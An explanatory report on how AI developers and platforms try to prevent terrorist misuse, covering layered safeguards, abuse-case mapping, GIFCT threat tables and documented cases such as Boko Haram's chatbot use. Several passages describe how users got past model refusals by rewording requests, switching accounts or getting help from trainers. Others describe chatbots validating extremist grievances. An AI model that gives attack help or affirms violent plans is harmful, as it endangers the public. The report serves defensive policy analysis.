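# How AI developers and platforms try to prevent terrorist misuse, before and after release

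## What is layered mitigation, and what is it meant to prevent?

Layered mitigation is the use of several imperfect defences at different stages of a system's life, so that one may catch what another misses. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) models and companies that run online services both rely on it to keep terrorists from using their products for violence. For example, a model may refuse most requests for help with an attack but answer a reworded one. A filter may then block the answer, and if it does not, an investigator may notice the account a week later. The industry uses the term "safeguard" or "guardrail" for any of these measures meant to stop a model from giving harmful help.

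The people concerned are terrorist and violent extremist (TVE) actors, meaning people or groups who use or promote violence for ideological ends. TVE is the industry's usual umbrella term, but it has no single agreed definition. *Artificial Intelligence*, a policy brief (Saltman and Gilmour, 2025), points out that government lists of terrorist organisations omit some violent extremist groups. *Closing the Gap* (Heath, 2026) found that OpenAI and Anthropic both mention extremism in recent system cards, the documents published with a model to report its tests and safeguards, but do not define it there. Heath consults for both companies as a tester and runs a start-up in the same line of work.

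Saltman and Gilmour work for the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), a non-profit led by technology companies that coordinates their work against terrorist use of their services. It began in 2017 with four members and had 39 at the end of 2025, five of which offered AI, according to GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026). Anthropic joined in 2025 and X, a founding member, left. Members must publicly prohibit terrorist activity, handle user reports and appeals, and publish regular transparency reports. YouTube chaired the board in 2025 and Meta took over for 2026, so GIFCT's accounts of the industry's defences largely describe its own members' work.

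### Mobilisation, radicalisation and recruitment

*AI Threats and Opportunities* (GIFCT, 2025), the December report of GIFCT's Artificial Intelligence Working Group, sorts misuse by purpose. According to a note in the report, independent experts produce such papers, which do not necessarily represent GIFCT's views. However, one of the report's three authors, Skip Gilmour, is the GIFCT director who co-wrote the earlier brief.

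Mobilisation means planning and carrying out violence. The group's examples include looking up information on weapons or tactics, getting help with an attack plan, setting up infrastructure for cyberattacks and rehearsing in simulated environments. They also include planning attacks with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, which the group judged less likely but more damaging.

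Radicalisation is the process of drawing people towards violent extremism. Generative models let a propagandist translate, polish and mass-produce text, images and video with little technical skill. A chatbot that imitates an extremist can also draw people in through conversation, by building emotional attachment over time and isolating them.

The group considers recruitment the less common use. It consists of analysing networks and audiences to find people who may be receptive, then tailoring the approach to them. This overlaps with radicalisation, since the tailored approach is itself propaganda.

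The grouping is useful because different defences suit different purposes. Refusing to answer a question about weapons directly addresses mobilisation, but does nothing about a translated poster already circulating on another company's service. Checking messages one at a time will miss a dependency that grows over months of conversation. The working group expects AI to speed up existing low-tech methods of mobilisation, but thinks it is unlikely to replace every step. In radicalisation, the group thinks AI can transform how extremists make and spread their material. Researchers use the term "uplift" for the help a model gives beyond what a person could have obtained without it in a similar time.

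### Developers and platforms

An AI developer controls what a model answers, while a platform hosts what people post. Some companies do both (Google develops the Gemini models and owns YouTube), but they see different aspects of the same misuse in each role.

A developer that runs its own chatbot can see a user's requests, the chatbot's replies and the account's pattern of use. It can retrain the model, filter requests and replies, or close the account, but it usually cannot see what the user does with the text afterwards. A platform can see a post, the account that published it and the people who share or report it, and it can remove the post or suspend the user. It usually cannot see the conversation that produced the post.

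Saltman and Gilmour describe the tools on each side. Platforms can recognise the logos of known groups, classify text by its language and context, and estimate whether a new account belongs to someone they have already banned. Many also compare uploads with hashes, the digital fingerprints of known files. GIFCT's shared database held about 2.4 million of them in 2025. These methods still work on much AI-generated material, because a platform can judge a post without knowing how it was made, but they work less well on new material. *Terrorist Use of Generative AI*, an explainer from Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works to disrupt terrorists online, warns that generative tools could turn one image into thousands of variants that no longer match the stored hash.

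Developers face a different task, since the harmful text does not exist until the model writes it. Saltman and Gilmour name two features that address this. Prompt filtering checks a request before it reaches the model. Contextual guardrails let the model consider earlier messages, so a series of requests can look suspicious even when each one looks harmless on its own.

A developer sees less of how people use its model when another business builds the model into its own product. Anthropic lets such customers choose whether to pass on identifiers for their users, and says that it can pinpoint violations more precisely if they do. A developer cannot see how people use an open-weight model, which is published as files that anyone can download and run. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) note in *International AI Safety Report 2025* that people can use and modify such models without the original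 developer's oversight. The developer also cannot recall the files after publishing them.

Even with a full view, the developer's task is hard because these models are general-purpose. The same system serves a student writing about a bombing campaign, a journalist checking how a group raises money, a researcher testing emergency plans and a person preparing an attack, and their questions may be word for word the same. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about weaknesses in national responses to biological threats, where the answer can serve education and defence but can also inform an attacker. Removing the knowledge from the model takes it from everyone. *The Challenge and the Potential Promise of AI* (Millar, 2026) adds that the capabilities extremists can exploit for propaganda and recruitment also support the work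 of preventing extremism. The burden of a stricter safeguard therefore falls mostly on legitimate users.

### Defence in depth

Engineers in other fields call the layered approach defence in depth. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) describes nuclear power as its most prominent user. The paper opens with a near-disaster in 1961, when a US bomber broke up over North Carolina and released two nuclear bombs, one of which began its detonation process. That bomb had four safety mechanisms. The fall disengaged one, the break-up of the aircraft defeated two more, and the fourth prevented a detonation.

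A single accident had removed three of the four layers. This is why nuclear engineers want layers to be independent, so that they don't all fail for the same reason. The Fukushima plant had external power lines, emergency generators and backup batteries, but the 2011 tsunami disabled several of them at once. Ee and colleagues list two related principles, diversity of design and redundancy, meaning backups.

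Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show that the benefit of combining techniques depends on whether they fail independently. One technique that fails 1 time in 100 leaves a risk of 0.01. Ten weaker techniques that each fail 1 time in 10 leave a risk of 0.1^10, or one in ten billion, if their failures are independent and harm requires all ten to fail. If the ten always fail together, the risk is 0.1, ten times the risk with the single technique.

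Real systems fall somewhere between. For two layers the rule is:

P(both fail) = P(first fails) × P(second fails, given that the first has failed)

As an invented example, suppose a model's training lets through 10% of harmful requests, and a filter also misses 10% of all harmful requests. If the two fail independently, 1% of harmful requests get past both. But if the wording that defeats the training also tends to defeat the filter, so that the filter misses 60% of the requests that get past the training, then 6% get past both. Testing each layer separately would not reveal the difference, because each misses 10% in both cases.

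Dung and Mai compared seven techniques for making AI systems safe and tentatively concluded that the techniques share many failure modes. They were concerned with catastrophe caused by highly capable AI, so the finding does not transfer directly to terrorist misuse. But the same calculation applies to both, since safeguards that share weaknesses are more likely to fail together than independent ones. The calculation may even understate the risk from terrorists. Unlike a natural disaster such as a tsunami, an attacker can keep trying until a request gets past every safeguard, which makes a shared weakness more dangerous than its average frequency suggests.

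Bengio and colleagues arrange the layers for AI in a sequence: training, controls on the working product, monitoring after release, and the resilience of society. The last layer lies mostly outside AI companies. It includes controls on the materials needed for a biological attack, which cleverly worded prompts do not defeat.

### The life of a model, from design to revision

Planning starts with abuse cases, which describe who might misuse a system, for what purpose and through which feature. In abuse-case mapping, staff list and group these cases so that they can match tests and safeguards to them. To help decide what to address first, they use a threat matrix, a grid that places each threat by its likelihood and potential harm.

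Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes the steps one developer takes. It is a company's account of its own product, so it is useful for the order of the steps but does not prove that they work. Anthropic writes a usage policy and asks outside specialists, including experts in terrorism and radicalisation, to test it with difficult requests. Their findings shape the policy, the training and the detection systems. In training, the model learns to decline harmful tasks and to distinguish discussion of a sensitive subject from an attempt to cause harm. Part of this is fine-tuning, which is further training that adjusts the behaviour of a model that already has general knowledge.

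Before release, Anthropic tests the model on clear violations, ambiguous cases and long conversations. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and high-yield explosives, it also works with governments and private firms to measure uplift, or how much the model would help someone develop them. Developers commonly also use red-teaming, in which people or programs act as adversaries to find a system's failures. The results appear in the system card.

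A developer's safety framework is its published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. This policy helps determine which test results can delay or restrict a release. Heath reports that the frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind do not treat terrorism and violent extremism as a distinct risk, although OpenAI's names terrorists among those who might seek chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Developers therefore address propaganda and recruitment mainly through usage policies and routine testing.

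Once the model is in use, classifiers monitor conversations. These programs sort text, images or behaviour into categories such as permitted or suspect. When one of Anthropic's classifiers flags a request, the system can add instructions that steer the reply or, in a narrow set of cases, block it. Anthropic can also warn users or close their accounts. Cases that automation cannot settle go to human review, in which trained staff assess the flagged conversation or account. A few cases end in a referral, in which a company reports a user to the police on its own initiative rather than in response to a police request. Other staff look for patterns across many conversations and accounts, and their findings inform later training, filters and policy.

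The condition of independence applies to this cycle too. Anthropic builds its classifiers from Claude models and also uses its own models to grade the pre-release tests, with human review as an additional check. *Builder, Defender, Breaker (2026)*, a paper on software security, argues that when related AI models build, defend and test a system, their errors correlate and some flaws go undetected at every stage. The paper does not show whether Claude and its classifiers share blind spots on terrorism, but Anthropic's use of related models is a reason to check, and it makes reviewers and outside testers who do not depend on the same model more valuable.

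### GIFCT's table of mitigations

The GIFCT working group made a table of the measures available to companies, divided into four kinds. A company can apply three of these kinds to its own product, and the fourth requires cooperation.

| Kind of measure | What it includes | Limits the working group states |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-launch | Internal and external red-teaming; safety by design; training models to refuse; fine-tuning on TVE data | Red-teaming quality varies drastically; the work needs complex and sensitive data; costs can be high |
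| Hardware and technological | Preventing changes to a model; encrypting safeguards; logic locks; TVE-specific detection tools | Hardware safeguards are typically untested at scale; they cannot address all behavioural risks; they may constrain innovation |
| Content moderation | Prompt filtering; detecting and removing outputs that break the rules; user reporting; multilingual moderation | Gaps by language and region; over-moderation; misclassified free speech; small companies often lack resources |
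| Collaborative | Joint red-teaming; outside expert review; continuous risk assessment; work with police and civil society; reports from trusted flaggers | Heavy demands on resources and sustained effort; legal and privacy constraints; little uptake among small AI firms |

The group presents this as a snapshot of current and future measures, so companies may not generally use every measure listed. It says that evidence remains limited on whether companies deploy these defences sufficiently or apply them too widely. Most of its examples are general security tools or AI rules. Only one, expert review by two organisations that study extremism, is specific to terrorist misuse. *GIFCT's 2025 Working Groups Deliver Multistakeholder Outputs Progressing Safety Efforts Online* (Charley G., 2026) lists signal-sharing, gaming and youth, and terrorist financing as the themes for 2026, with no separate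 group on AI, so an update may not come soon.

The table also understates one problem for the independence of the layers by listing language gaps only under content moderation. Bengio and colleagues report that chatbots are more likely to act harmfully in languages that are scarce in their training data. A company with few speakers of a language among its testers and moderators may therefore be weak at several layers for the same reason.

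Other limits in the table apply to all four kinds. Risk persists while some models, including open-source ones, lack adequate safeguards, and extremists who build their own AI systems can undermine everyone else's precautions. The working group also states that mitigation "can rarely prevent determined misuse". That admission carries some weight because it comes from a forum led by the companies whose products are at issue. The narrower aim of layered mitigation is then to stop casual attempts and slow persistent ones, ideally leaving a trace that someone can follow up.

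## What have terrorists done with AI, and how much has it helped them?

Terrorists have used AI to make and translate propaganda, to look things up and, in some cases, to plan attacks. How much it helped them is harder to establish, because attackers rarely publish their conversations with a chatbot and security services release few details. Some of this use is documented in evidence that outsiders can examine, such as a propaganda video or chat logs in a court file. Some is alleged, based only on statements by an investigator, a company or a former fighter. Much of the remaining literature consists of forecasts. A company that ranks threats by likelihood has to distinguish documented use from allegations and forecasts, or it may mistake a much-discussed scenario for a common one.

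August Pfluger, who chairs a US House subcommittee on counterterrorism, asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO) in March 2026 to study how malicious actors use AI. He warned that the nature and scope of the problem "are not well understood", according to Nextgov's *Lawmaker calls for GAO review of threat actors weaponizing AI* (2026).

### Four attacks in 2025

GIFCT's working group lists attacks in Las Vegas, Palm Springs, Pirkkala and New Orleans as incidents that reportedly involved AI in planning or ideation. AI's role differed in each attack.

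On 1 January 2025 a serving soldier blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a hotel in Las Vegas. Police said he had used ChatGPT to plan the attack, according to a CBS News report cited by GIFCT. The FBI described the case as an apparent suicide, so it is doubtful that it belongs on a list of terrorist incidents.

In May 2025 a bomb exploded outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. The FBI called it an act of terrorism and, CNBC reported, said the suspects had used an AI chat program to help plan it. This is an allegation by investigators, but it is specific, and of the four cases it is the clearest example of a terrorist attack whose planners used a chatbot.

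The same month, a 16-year-old stabbed classmates at a school in Pirkkala, Finland. He had used ChatGPT to help write a manifesto, according to DW's *Could AI help al-Qaida and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026). Finnish police investigated the stabbings as attempted murder. A manifesto can spread an attacker's ideas, but help writing one does not make a knife attack easier to carry out.

The New Orleans attack fits the list least well. On 1 January 2025 a man inspired by the Islamic State drove a truck into a crowd in the French Quarter and killed 14 people, and the FBI treated the attack as terrorism. The BBC article that GIFCT cites is about his Meta smart glasses. Broekaert and Clarke write in *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, an essay on how the Islamic State adopts technology, that he used smart glasses to scout the area beforehand. Refusals and prompt filters could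 not have stopped him from using a wearable camera, so the case offers little evidence about chatbots.

In April 2025, authorities in Vienna arrested an 18-year-old Islamic State sympathiser on suspicion of planning to target the Israeli embassy and a Shia mosque. Broekaert and Clarke report that investigators found no imminent plot, but did find ChatGPT logs full of violent fantasies and questions about explosives. Public reporting has not made clear whether the model's safeguards worked.

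### Islamic State supporters online

Propaganda is the best-documented terrorist use of AI because anyone who monitors extremist channels can see it. According to Broekaert and Clarke, Islamic State supporters first experimented with AI around 2023, when they began posting AI-generated images. In August 2023, an unofficial pro-Islamic State outlet published advice on using ChatGPT safely. After the group attacked a Moscow concert hall in March 2024, a supporter circulated an AI-generated news bulletin about the attack. Other supporters then argued over whether their religion permitted such tools, and later videos blurred the AI-generated newsreader's face.

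In June 2025 an article in *Voice of Khorasan*, the magazine of the Islamic State's branch in Afghanistan and Pakistan, declared the use of AI a personal religious duty. The publishers soon retracted that wording but left the rest of the article in circulation. Broekaert and Clarke found that the article showed a shallow understanding of the technology. Much of its advice was banal, including a suggestion to ask a chatbot for modest-fashion business ideas. Broekaert and Clarke also found little evidence that AI-assisted propaganda had enlarged the group's audience, brought in recruits or led people to violence.

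Supporters on the group's own chat server have discussed using chatbots for explosives, drones and cyberattacks. The two analysts mostly saw talk about possibilities there, but they could not rule out that users shared results in more private channels. Yuri Neves and Emily Klein of Moonshot, an organisation that works against online threats, have seen similar activity on Telegram. They found that extremists share prompts and split the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions, DW reports.

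Some claims about organised groups are weaker still. The researchers Broekaert and Clarke have suggested that al-Qaeda's affiliate in the Sahel may use open AI models to modify drones, because its drones have gained features that such models could help with. They say that more evidence is needed. An experienced engineer could have made the same improvements without AI.

### Interviews with former Boko Haram members

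The fullest account of an organised group's use of AI is *"God has helped us, and so will AI"*, a July 2026 study by Antonia Juelich of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy. It examines both factions of Boko Haram, a jihadist movement in north-east Nigeria: Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), which is aligned with the Islamic State, and its rival, Jamā'at Ahl as-Sunnah lid-Da'wah wa'l-Jihād (JAS).

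Juelich held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. She had worked on the conflict for almost a decade but still needed to build a lot of trust before people would talk, she says in MCAC's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026). Press accounts disagree about the interview dates. Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) gives 2025 and 2026, while Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) gives mainly 2023 and 2024. The later dates are more plausible because they agree with Chow's *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks* (2026), which places the interviews in the year before publication and the AI use in 2024 and the first half of 2025.

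The former members named ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. They described asking for help with weapons and explosives before an attack, with tactics during it, and with working out what had gone wrong after it. One fighter recalled that the group sent 200 men on an operation and lost 60. He credited AI with teaching commanders that a well-coordinated unit of 20 could sometimes do better.

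Foreign jihadists, some with links to the Islamic State, came to train selected commanders from both factions to use the tools. One session drew 30 to 50 leaders and fighters from across ISWAP's territory. Each faction then set up specialist units to manage accounts and paid subscriptions. The units had between five and 20 members, according to the Hebrew-language article *How AI Chatbots Became Part of Islamic Terrorism's Arsenal* (Kahan, 2026). Ordinary fighters generally could not use the chatbots themselves, so they passed questions up the chain of command and received answers back.

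The chatbots sometimes refused, but interviewees described refusals as manageable because trained users knew ways around them, could ask outside trainers for help and could move to another account. Recognising the same people when they return matters more against such a group than the wording of a single reply.

AI advice could also go badly wrong. ISWAP used AI advice to copy motorcycle jumps from a film so that its fighters could clear defensive trenches. Eighteen men died in training and eight made the jump, according to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*.

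HSToday notes that the study does not measure how much AI improved Boko Haram's capabilities or claim that it made otherwise impossible attacks possible. The findings rest on what former fighters remember, sometimes years later. The fighters may misjudge what caused a success, overstate how sophisticated their former group was, or tell a researcher what they think she wants to hear. The group also had help besides AI. eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks* mentions the internet and both foreign and home-grown expertise, and the trainers who brought the laptops may also have brought useful experience. A fighter who saw bombs improve after the trainers arrived could not easily tell whether the cause was AI or the trainers' experience.

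Even so, the testimony deserves weight as evidence that the group used AI. Members of rival factions independently described training and dedicated units, and an organisation has little reason to pay for subscriptions and ration access to a tool it finds useless. The testimony is much weaker evidence of how many attacks succeeded because of AI. It also describes models from 2025 or earlier, and Juelich did not test whether the same methods would defeat current safeguards.

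Developers hold records that could settle some questions about how terrorists have used AI and how much it has helped them, provided the developers can identify the accounts. Kahan writes that Anthropic reported one such case, in which Houthi forces in Yemen used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write missile guidance software.

Anthropic is the only source for who the users were. Kahan adds that a group linked to Iran used the model to draw up recommendations for attacks on US Navy ships.

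### What a count of incidents can show

Tech Against Terrorism keeps a tracker of incidents in which people used AI for operational help in a real plot or attack. In July 2026 it listed more than 30 cases involving at least 11 tools, and the organisation linked these cases to more than 70 deaths. The organisation also runs a benchmark that tests models for terrorist misuse, so it has a professional interest in the problem.

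The death toll belongs to the attacks, and AI's share of it is unknown. To estimate that share, a researcher would need to know:

harm due to AI = harm that occurred − harm that would have occurred without AI

The tracker gives a figure for the harm that occurred, but nobody can observe what the same people would have done without a chatbot. Suppose an attacker asks a chatbot for a building's opening hours and then kills ten people there. A count of deaths from AI-assisted attacks could include all ten, even though he could have found the hours on the building's website.

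Descriptions of a single case can also differ enough to change how a database would record it. According to a report summarised by United with Israel, the man accused of starting a deadly California fire in January 2025 used ChatGPT to plan the arson. DW describes a more limited use, in which he had ChatGPT make pictures of cities on fire and asked it who would be legally liable if a cigarette started a blaze.

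Such counts probably miss cases too, because many foiled plots never become public and a prosecution may reveal a chat log only months or years after the conversation. Small Wars Journal cites research by Broekaert and a colleague, Webber, who found a significant increase in plots involving commercial AI tools during 2025. Part of any such increase would occur even if AI gave attackers no advantage, because more people now use chatbots for everyday research. Rueben Dass, a terrorism researcher in Singapore, told DW that he expects many more attacks to involve AI in some way but does not expect AI to cause many more attacks.

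### Efficiency or transformation

Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin (2026), three researchers at Coventry University, make a detailed sceptical case in *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?* They start from the idea of an affordance, which is something a tool lets its user do, whether or not the designer intended it. Their example is the Memopark, a cheap Swiss timer that reminded motorists when their parking was about to run out. In the 1970s the Provisional IRA found that it also worked in bombs. The researchers argue that terrorists tend to innovate in this way, with ordinary objects that are cheap, reliable and close to hand.

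They then judge generative AI by its capability, availability and effect. It can speed up producing propaganda and researching targets, but terrorists could already do both with a laptop and public sources. Models also produce false information, and a conversation with one may leave evidence for the police. The tools are cheap and easy to use, but they require internet access, and only 13% of people in Chad were online in 2025.

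They are most doubtful about how much the propaganda influences people. People filter what they read through their existing beliefs and social ties, so more propaganda does not bring in proportionally more recruits. Everyone else can now publish more too, so terrorists must compete for the same limited attention. Followers who prize religious authority may also think less of a message if a machine wrote it.

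The argument draws on political leaders' warnings after 2001 that terrorists would acquire weapons of mass destruction and launch devastating cyberattacks. Meanwhile, attackers used knives and vehicles, and Glazzard and colleagues say that nobody can yet confidently attribute a destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organisation. Spending money and attention on a hypothetical threat leaves governments with less for current threats.

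Broekaert and Clarke reach a similar view from the Islamic State's record with drones and vehicle bombs. Supporters usually experiment first, many attempts fail, and the organisation endorses what works. So far its use of AI has followed what they call an efficiency logic, removing obstacles such as slow translation. They expect AI to make the worst scenarios more severe, but to only moderately worsen more likely ones, such as propaganda and operational planning. They also say small gains can add up to large effects. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* also predicts a "cumulative rather than revolutionary" result, but it quotes the Coventry paper in support, so it is not an entirely independent opinion.

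The Coventry paper appeared in May 2026, two months before Juelich's study, and part of it now looks dated. In a note, it cites the scholar Thomas Hegghammer's observation that jihadists appeared not to be using generative AI because they had no operational need for it. The Boko Haram interviews contradict this. They also weaken the point about internet access, since a faction needs only a few people with internet access if everyone else sends them questions. The paper also mentions a review of 28 studies on AI and terrorism. Only one of those studies considered what terrorists gain from easier access to information, and only in passing, so some evidence may be missing because few people looked for it.

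Their main conclusion is better supported. Boko Haram carried out bombings and raids long before it had chatbots, and the interviewees mostly described doing these things more effectively. Vision of Humanity's *Terror groups are using Frontier AI to improve their tactical planning* also interprets the study as evidence of better versions of existing tactics. But a group that wastes fewer fighters and makes fewer mistakes can attack more often and kill more people, even if every method it uses is old.

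Adam Hadley, the director of Tech Against Terrorism, accepts nearly all of the Coventry argument but draws a different conclusion. If terrorists prefer tools that are cheap, simple, adaptable and hard to detect, he argues, they should like an open-weight model with its safeguards removed. It runs on private hardware, where no company can see how it is used. His argument is strongest for smaller models, because the largest open-weight models need more computing power than an individual is likely to have at home. Removing refusals can also make a model perform worse. Broekaert and Clarke note that terrorists may not need the best model, and that Islamic State supporters have already praised local models for their privacy.

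Much of the disagreement is about what kind of knowledge attackers lack. Broekaert and Clarke distinguish explicit knowledge, which a manual can contain, from tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice. The Islamic State's vehicle bombs declined in quality towards the end of the battle of Mosul in 2017, mainly because many of its skilled engineers had died. A chatbot can easily replace a lost manual. It is less clear that it can replace an engineer, though a chatbot that answers follow-up questions comes closer than a manual does. Hadley told DW that it is one thing to find a bomb-making manual and "quite another to have a bomb-making coach". Tests that compare a model's answers with a web search measure part of this difference, but they are less informative about the effect of months of coaching.

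### Organised groups and people who radicalise alone

Hadley distinguishes organisations that direct their members to use AI from individuals who radicalise on their own, and he worries more about the individuals. The evidence about each group comes from different sources, and the two probably benefit from AI in different ways.

An organisation such as ISWAP already has experienced fighters, suppliers and money, so AI may add less to its knowledge than to a beginner's. But the organisation can keep trying after a refusal, share what works and pay for many accounts. People acting alone usually have none of that support, but for them a chatbot can take the place of what researchers call a virtual planner, someone in a conflict zone who encourages and advises an attacker online. Dass thinks lone attackers have, to some extent, switched from virtual planners to chatbots.

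The help need not be technical. Jaswant Singh Chail talked to a chatbot he regarded as his girlfriend about his plan to kill Queen Elizabeth. Police arrested him at Windsor Castle with a crossbow on Christmas Day 2021. A British court convicted him of treason rather than terrorism, so a strict count of terrorist cases would leave him out. Hadley argues that a model which withholds technical instructions may still settle a user's doubts or make the plan seem reasonable, and that small nudges add up over a long conversation. The 2026 Tumbler Ridge school shooting in Canada has also led to a legal dispute over the handling of such conversations.

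Glazzard and colleagues describe radicalisation as a social process that technology can assist but rarely causes. Klein told DW that there isn't necessarily evidence of AI creating more terrorists, but she thinks it can speed up radicalisation in someone already on that path by validating their grievances and agreeing with their beliefs. If she is right, the main effect would be faster radicalisation, which would give family, teachers and police less time to notice.

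### Mass-casualty weapons

Claims about terrorists using AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons are mostly predictions. Some of Juelich's interviewees said the group had considered mass-casualty weapons, but she describes its use of AI as conventional. GIFCT mentions a US federal case alleging AI-assisted chemical research, but not an attack.

Knowledge is only one of the obstacles. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) argues that AI appears to be lowering the knowledge barrier, while material and organisational barriers remain. Groups that depend on local people for recruits and resources also have a reason to avoid indiscriminate killing, because it could lose them that support. A lone attacker has no community to keep on side, and so less reason for restraint, but also has less help and equipment. Al-Qaeda had money, members and a research programme in the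 1990s and early 2000s, but Glazzard and colleagues say it has yet to demonstrate a serious operational capability with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The case for prioritising these weapons therefore depends much more on how many people a successful attack could kill than on what terrorists have done with AI so far.

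## How do developers list possible abuses and rank them by likelihood and impact?

Developers usually start from a list of abuse cases, then judge how likely each one is and how much harm it would do. The ranking influences which specialists they consult, what they test before release and which safeguards they build first. Terrorism is hard to rank because the attacks that could kill the most people, such as biological attacks, have the fewest past cases to learn from.

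### Abuse cases in software security

The method comes from software security. Engineers already wrote "use cases" to describe how people normally use a system, such as the steps a bank customer takes to check a balance at a cash machine. *Using Abuse Case Models for Security Requirements Analysis* (McDermott and Fox, 1999) adapted the idea by defining an "abuse case" as a complete interaction between a system and one or more actors that harms the system, one of the actors or someone else with a stake in the system. McDermott and Fox wanted a method that programmers and customers could follow without learning the mathematical models that security specialists use.

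McDermott and Fox consider an interaction complete only if it ends in actual harm. If an intruder sees the secret key that protects a session, that is not yet an abuse case, because nobody has used the key to read or change anything. It becomes one if the intruder then posts the key on a public website.

McDermott and Fox describe each attacker's resources, skills and objectives, whereas use cases describe ordinary users only briefly. Their example was an online laboratory where students practise attacking and defending computers. One possible intruder, the "Script Kiddie", works alone with other people's tools and spends about 24 hours on a target. Another, the "Nazgul", has superior skills and the budget of an organisation whose aims may include espionage or terrorism. It may spend up to 90 days and rehearse on a copy of the system. Both might want to read the laboratory's exercises, but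 McDermott and Fox list this as two abuse cases because the same defence may not stop both intruders. For example, a short encryption key might stop the Script Kiddie but not the Nazgul.

The designers then trace the routes through the system that could lead to the harm, and try to show that each route is closed. They can rank the cases and divide the testing budget accordingly. For an important case, they can have a test team with the same skills and resources as the attacker attempt the attack.

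### Abuse cases for AI

An abuse case for an AI product can follow the same pattern, with an actor, a purpose, a product feature, a harm and the existing safeguard against it. The examples below combine threats that GIFCT describes with safeguards that its staff and working group list. They illustrate the format and do not come from any company's own map.

| Actor | Purpose | Product feature | Harm | Existing safeguard |
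|---|---|---|---|---|
| An organised group's propaganda team | Reach readers in more languages | Translation and text generation | More extremist material in circulation | Prompt filtering; text classification on platforms |
| A person planning an attack alone | Learn about weapons or tactics | Chatbot answers | Deaths and injuries | Refusal training; contextual guardrails |
| An extremist who sets up a chatbot persona | Draw in an isolated person | Memory and personalisation | Dependence and radicalisation | User reporting; contextual guardrails |

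Writing each safeguard next to the harm it is meant to prevent makes gaps visible. A company may find that it relies on the same refusal training to prevent five kinds of abuse, or that it has no safeguard against another.

The method is harder to apply to a general-purpose model than to a laboratory server. The server has separate components, so an engineer can ask which ones an intruder would need. A chatbot offers nearly everything through one text box, so the product feature is less useful for telling abuse cases apart. The actor and the purpose matter more, but a developer often has to guess both from what the user has typed.

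The harm also happens outside the product. By McDermott and Fox's strict definition, an answer about explosives is not a complete abuse case until someone uses it to cause harm. A developer cannot wait for that, so it has to act on interactions that may never lead to harm.

McDermott and Fox also warned that a list becomes unwieldy if it includes every conceivable abuse, or if it separates cases by irrelevant details, such as two password thefts that differ only in the software used to type commands. But they advised caution about discarding a case because it seems unlikely. They described their experience as limited and their models as deliberately ambiguous and incomplete. Ambiguity and gaps are acceptable in a method for starting discussions, but they mean a finished list cannot prove that a product is safe.

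### Published maps of terrorist misuse

Saltman and Gilmour learned in conversations with GIFCT's partners that many AI providers draw up their own categories of harm. The two recommend a common set that smaller developers could adopt. GIFCT has itself published several maps of threats, which differ in what they count as a single threat.

*GIFCT Red Team Working Group* (Thorley, 2023), an early attempt to anticipate abuses, summarised what a panel from industry, government and civil society expected over about two years. The panel looked at generative AI, social media, decentralised networks, end-to-end encryption and 3D printing. It expected extremists to use generative AI to produce better propaganda more cheaply, personalise their recruitment and perhaps write malicious software. The propaganda forecast has proved largely accurate. However, the summary mentions attack planning only in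 connection with encrypted messaging. Within two years, investigators alleged that a chatbot had helped the people behind the Palm Springs bombing to plan it.

Saltman and Gilmour's April 2025 brief sorts possible abuses into five categories: evading content moderation, propaganda and disinformation, recruitment and radicalisation, attack planning, and attack operationalisation (using AI in the attack itself). They drew partly on a discussion with 40 researchers, practitioners, company staff and UN participants.

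The examples in the five categories are not equally strong evidence. The evasion category includes a real case, in which extremists covered the victims in footage of the 2019 Christchurch attack with cartoon characters to get past detection. The recruitment category includes a test in which researchers manipulated a chatbot into leading them to an al-Qaeda website, which shows only that the misuse was possible. The operationalisation category includes smart drones in Ukraine and fears about self-driving cars, but according to the source, terrorists had not yet fully deployed such capabilities.

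In December 2025, GIFCT's AI working group published a list of nine numbered threats. The last column below shows the April category closest to each threat.

| No. | Threat | Purpose | Closest category in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Looking up information on weapons or tactics | Mobilisation | Attack planning |
| 2 | Planning CBRN attacks | Mobilisation | Attack planning |
| 3 | Help with attack planning and with infrastructure for cyberattacks | Mobilisation | Attack planning |
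| 4 | Rehearsing attacks or devising tactics in simulated environments | Mobilisation | None |
| 5 | Translating, refining and mass-producing propaganda | Radicalisation | Propaganda and disinformation |
| 6 | Evading moderation | Radicalisation | Evading content moderation |
| 7 | Spreading material across platforms through AI-assisted networks | Radicalisation | None |
| 8 | Chatbots and personas that draw people in | Radicalisation | Recruitment and radicalisation |
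| 9 | Analysing networks and audiences to find receptive people | Recruitment | Recruitment and radicalisation |

The December list separates CBRN weapons from other attack planning, so the group can rank them differently. It has no numbered entry for the use of AI in the attack itself, although the group mentions autonomous AI agents as a possible source of new threats. It also puts attack planning and infrastructure for cyberattacks under one number. These require different skills and safeguards, so a company can learn little about either from a combined score.

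Tech Against Terrorism divides misuse much more finely. It had earlier developed a taxonomy of how extremists could use generative AI, both at the time and in future. The taxonomy behind its 2026 benchmark has 152 kinds of misuse in four domains and 13 pillars, though the press release for the launch, *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026), gives 151. The benchmark's first run covered 26 of these kinds of misuse. The organisation offers to help developers build the taxonomy into their tests, so it has an interest in the taxonomy being adopted.

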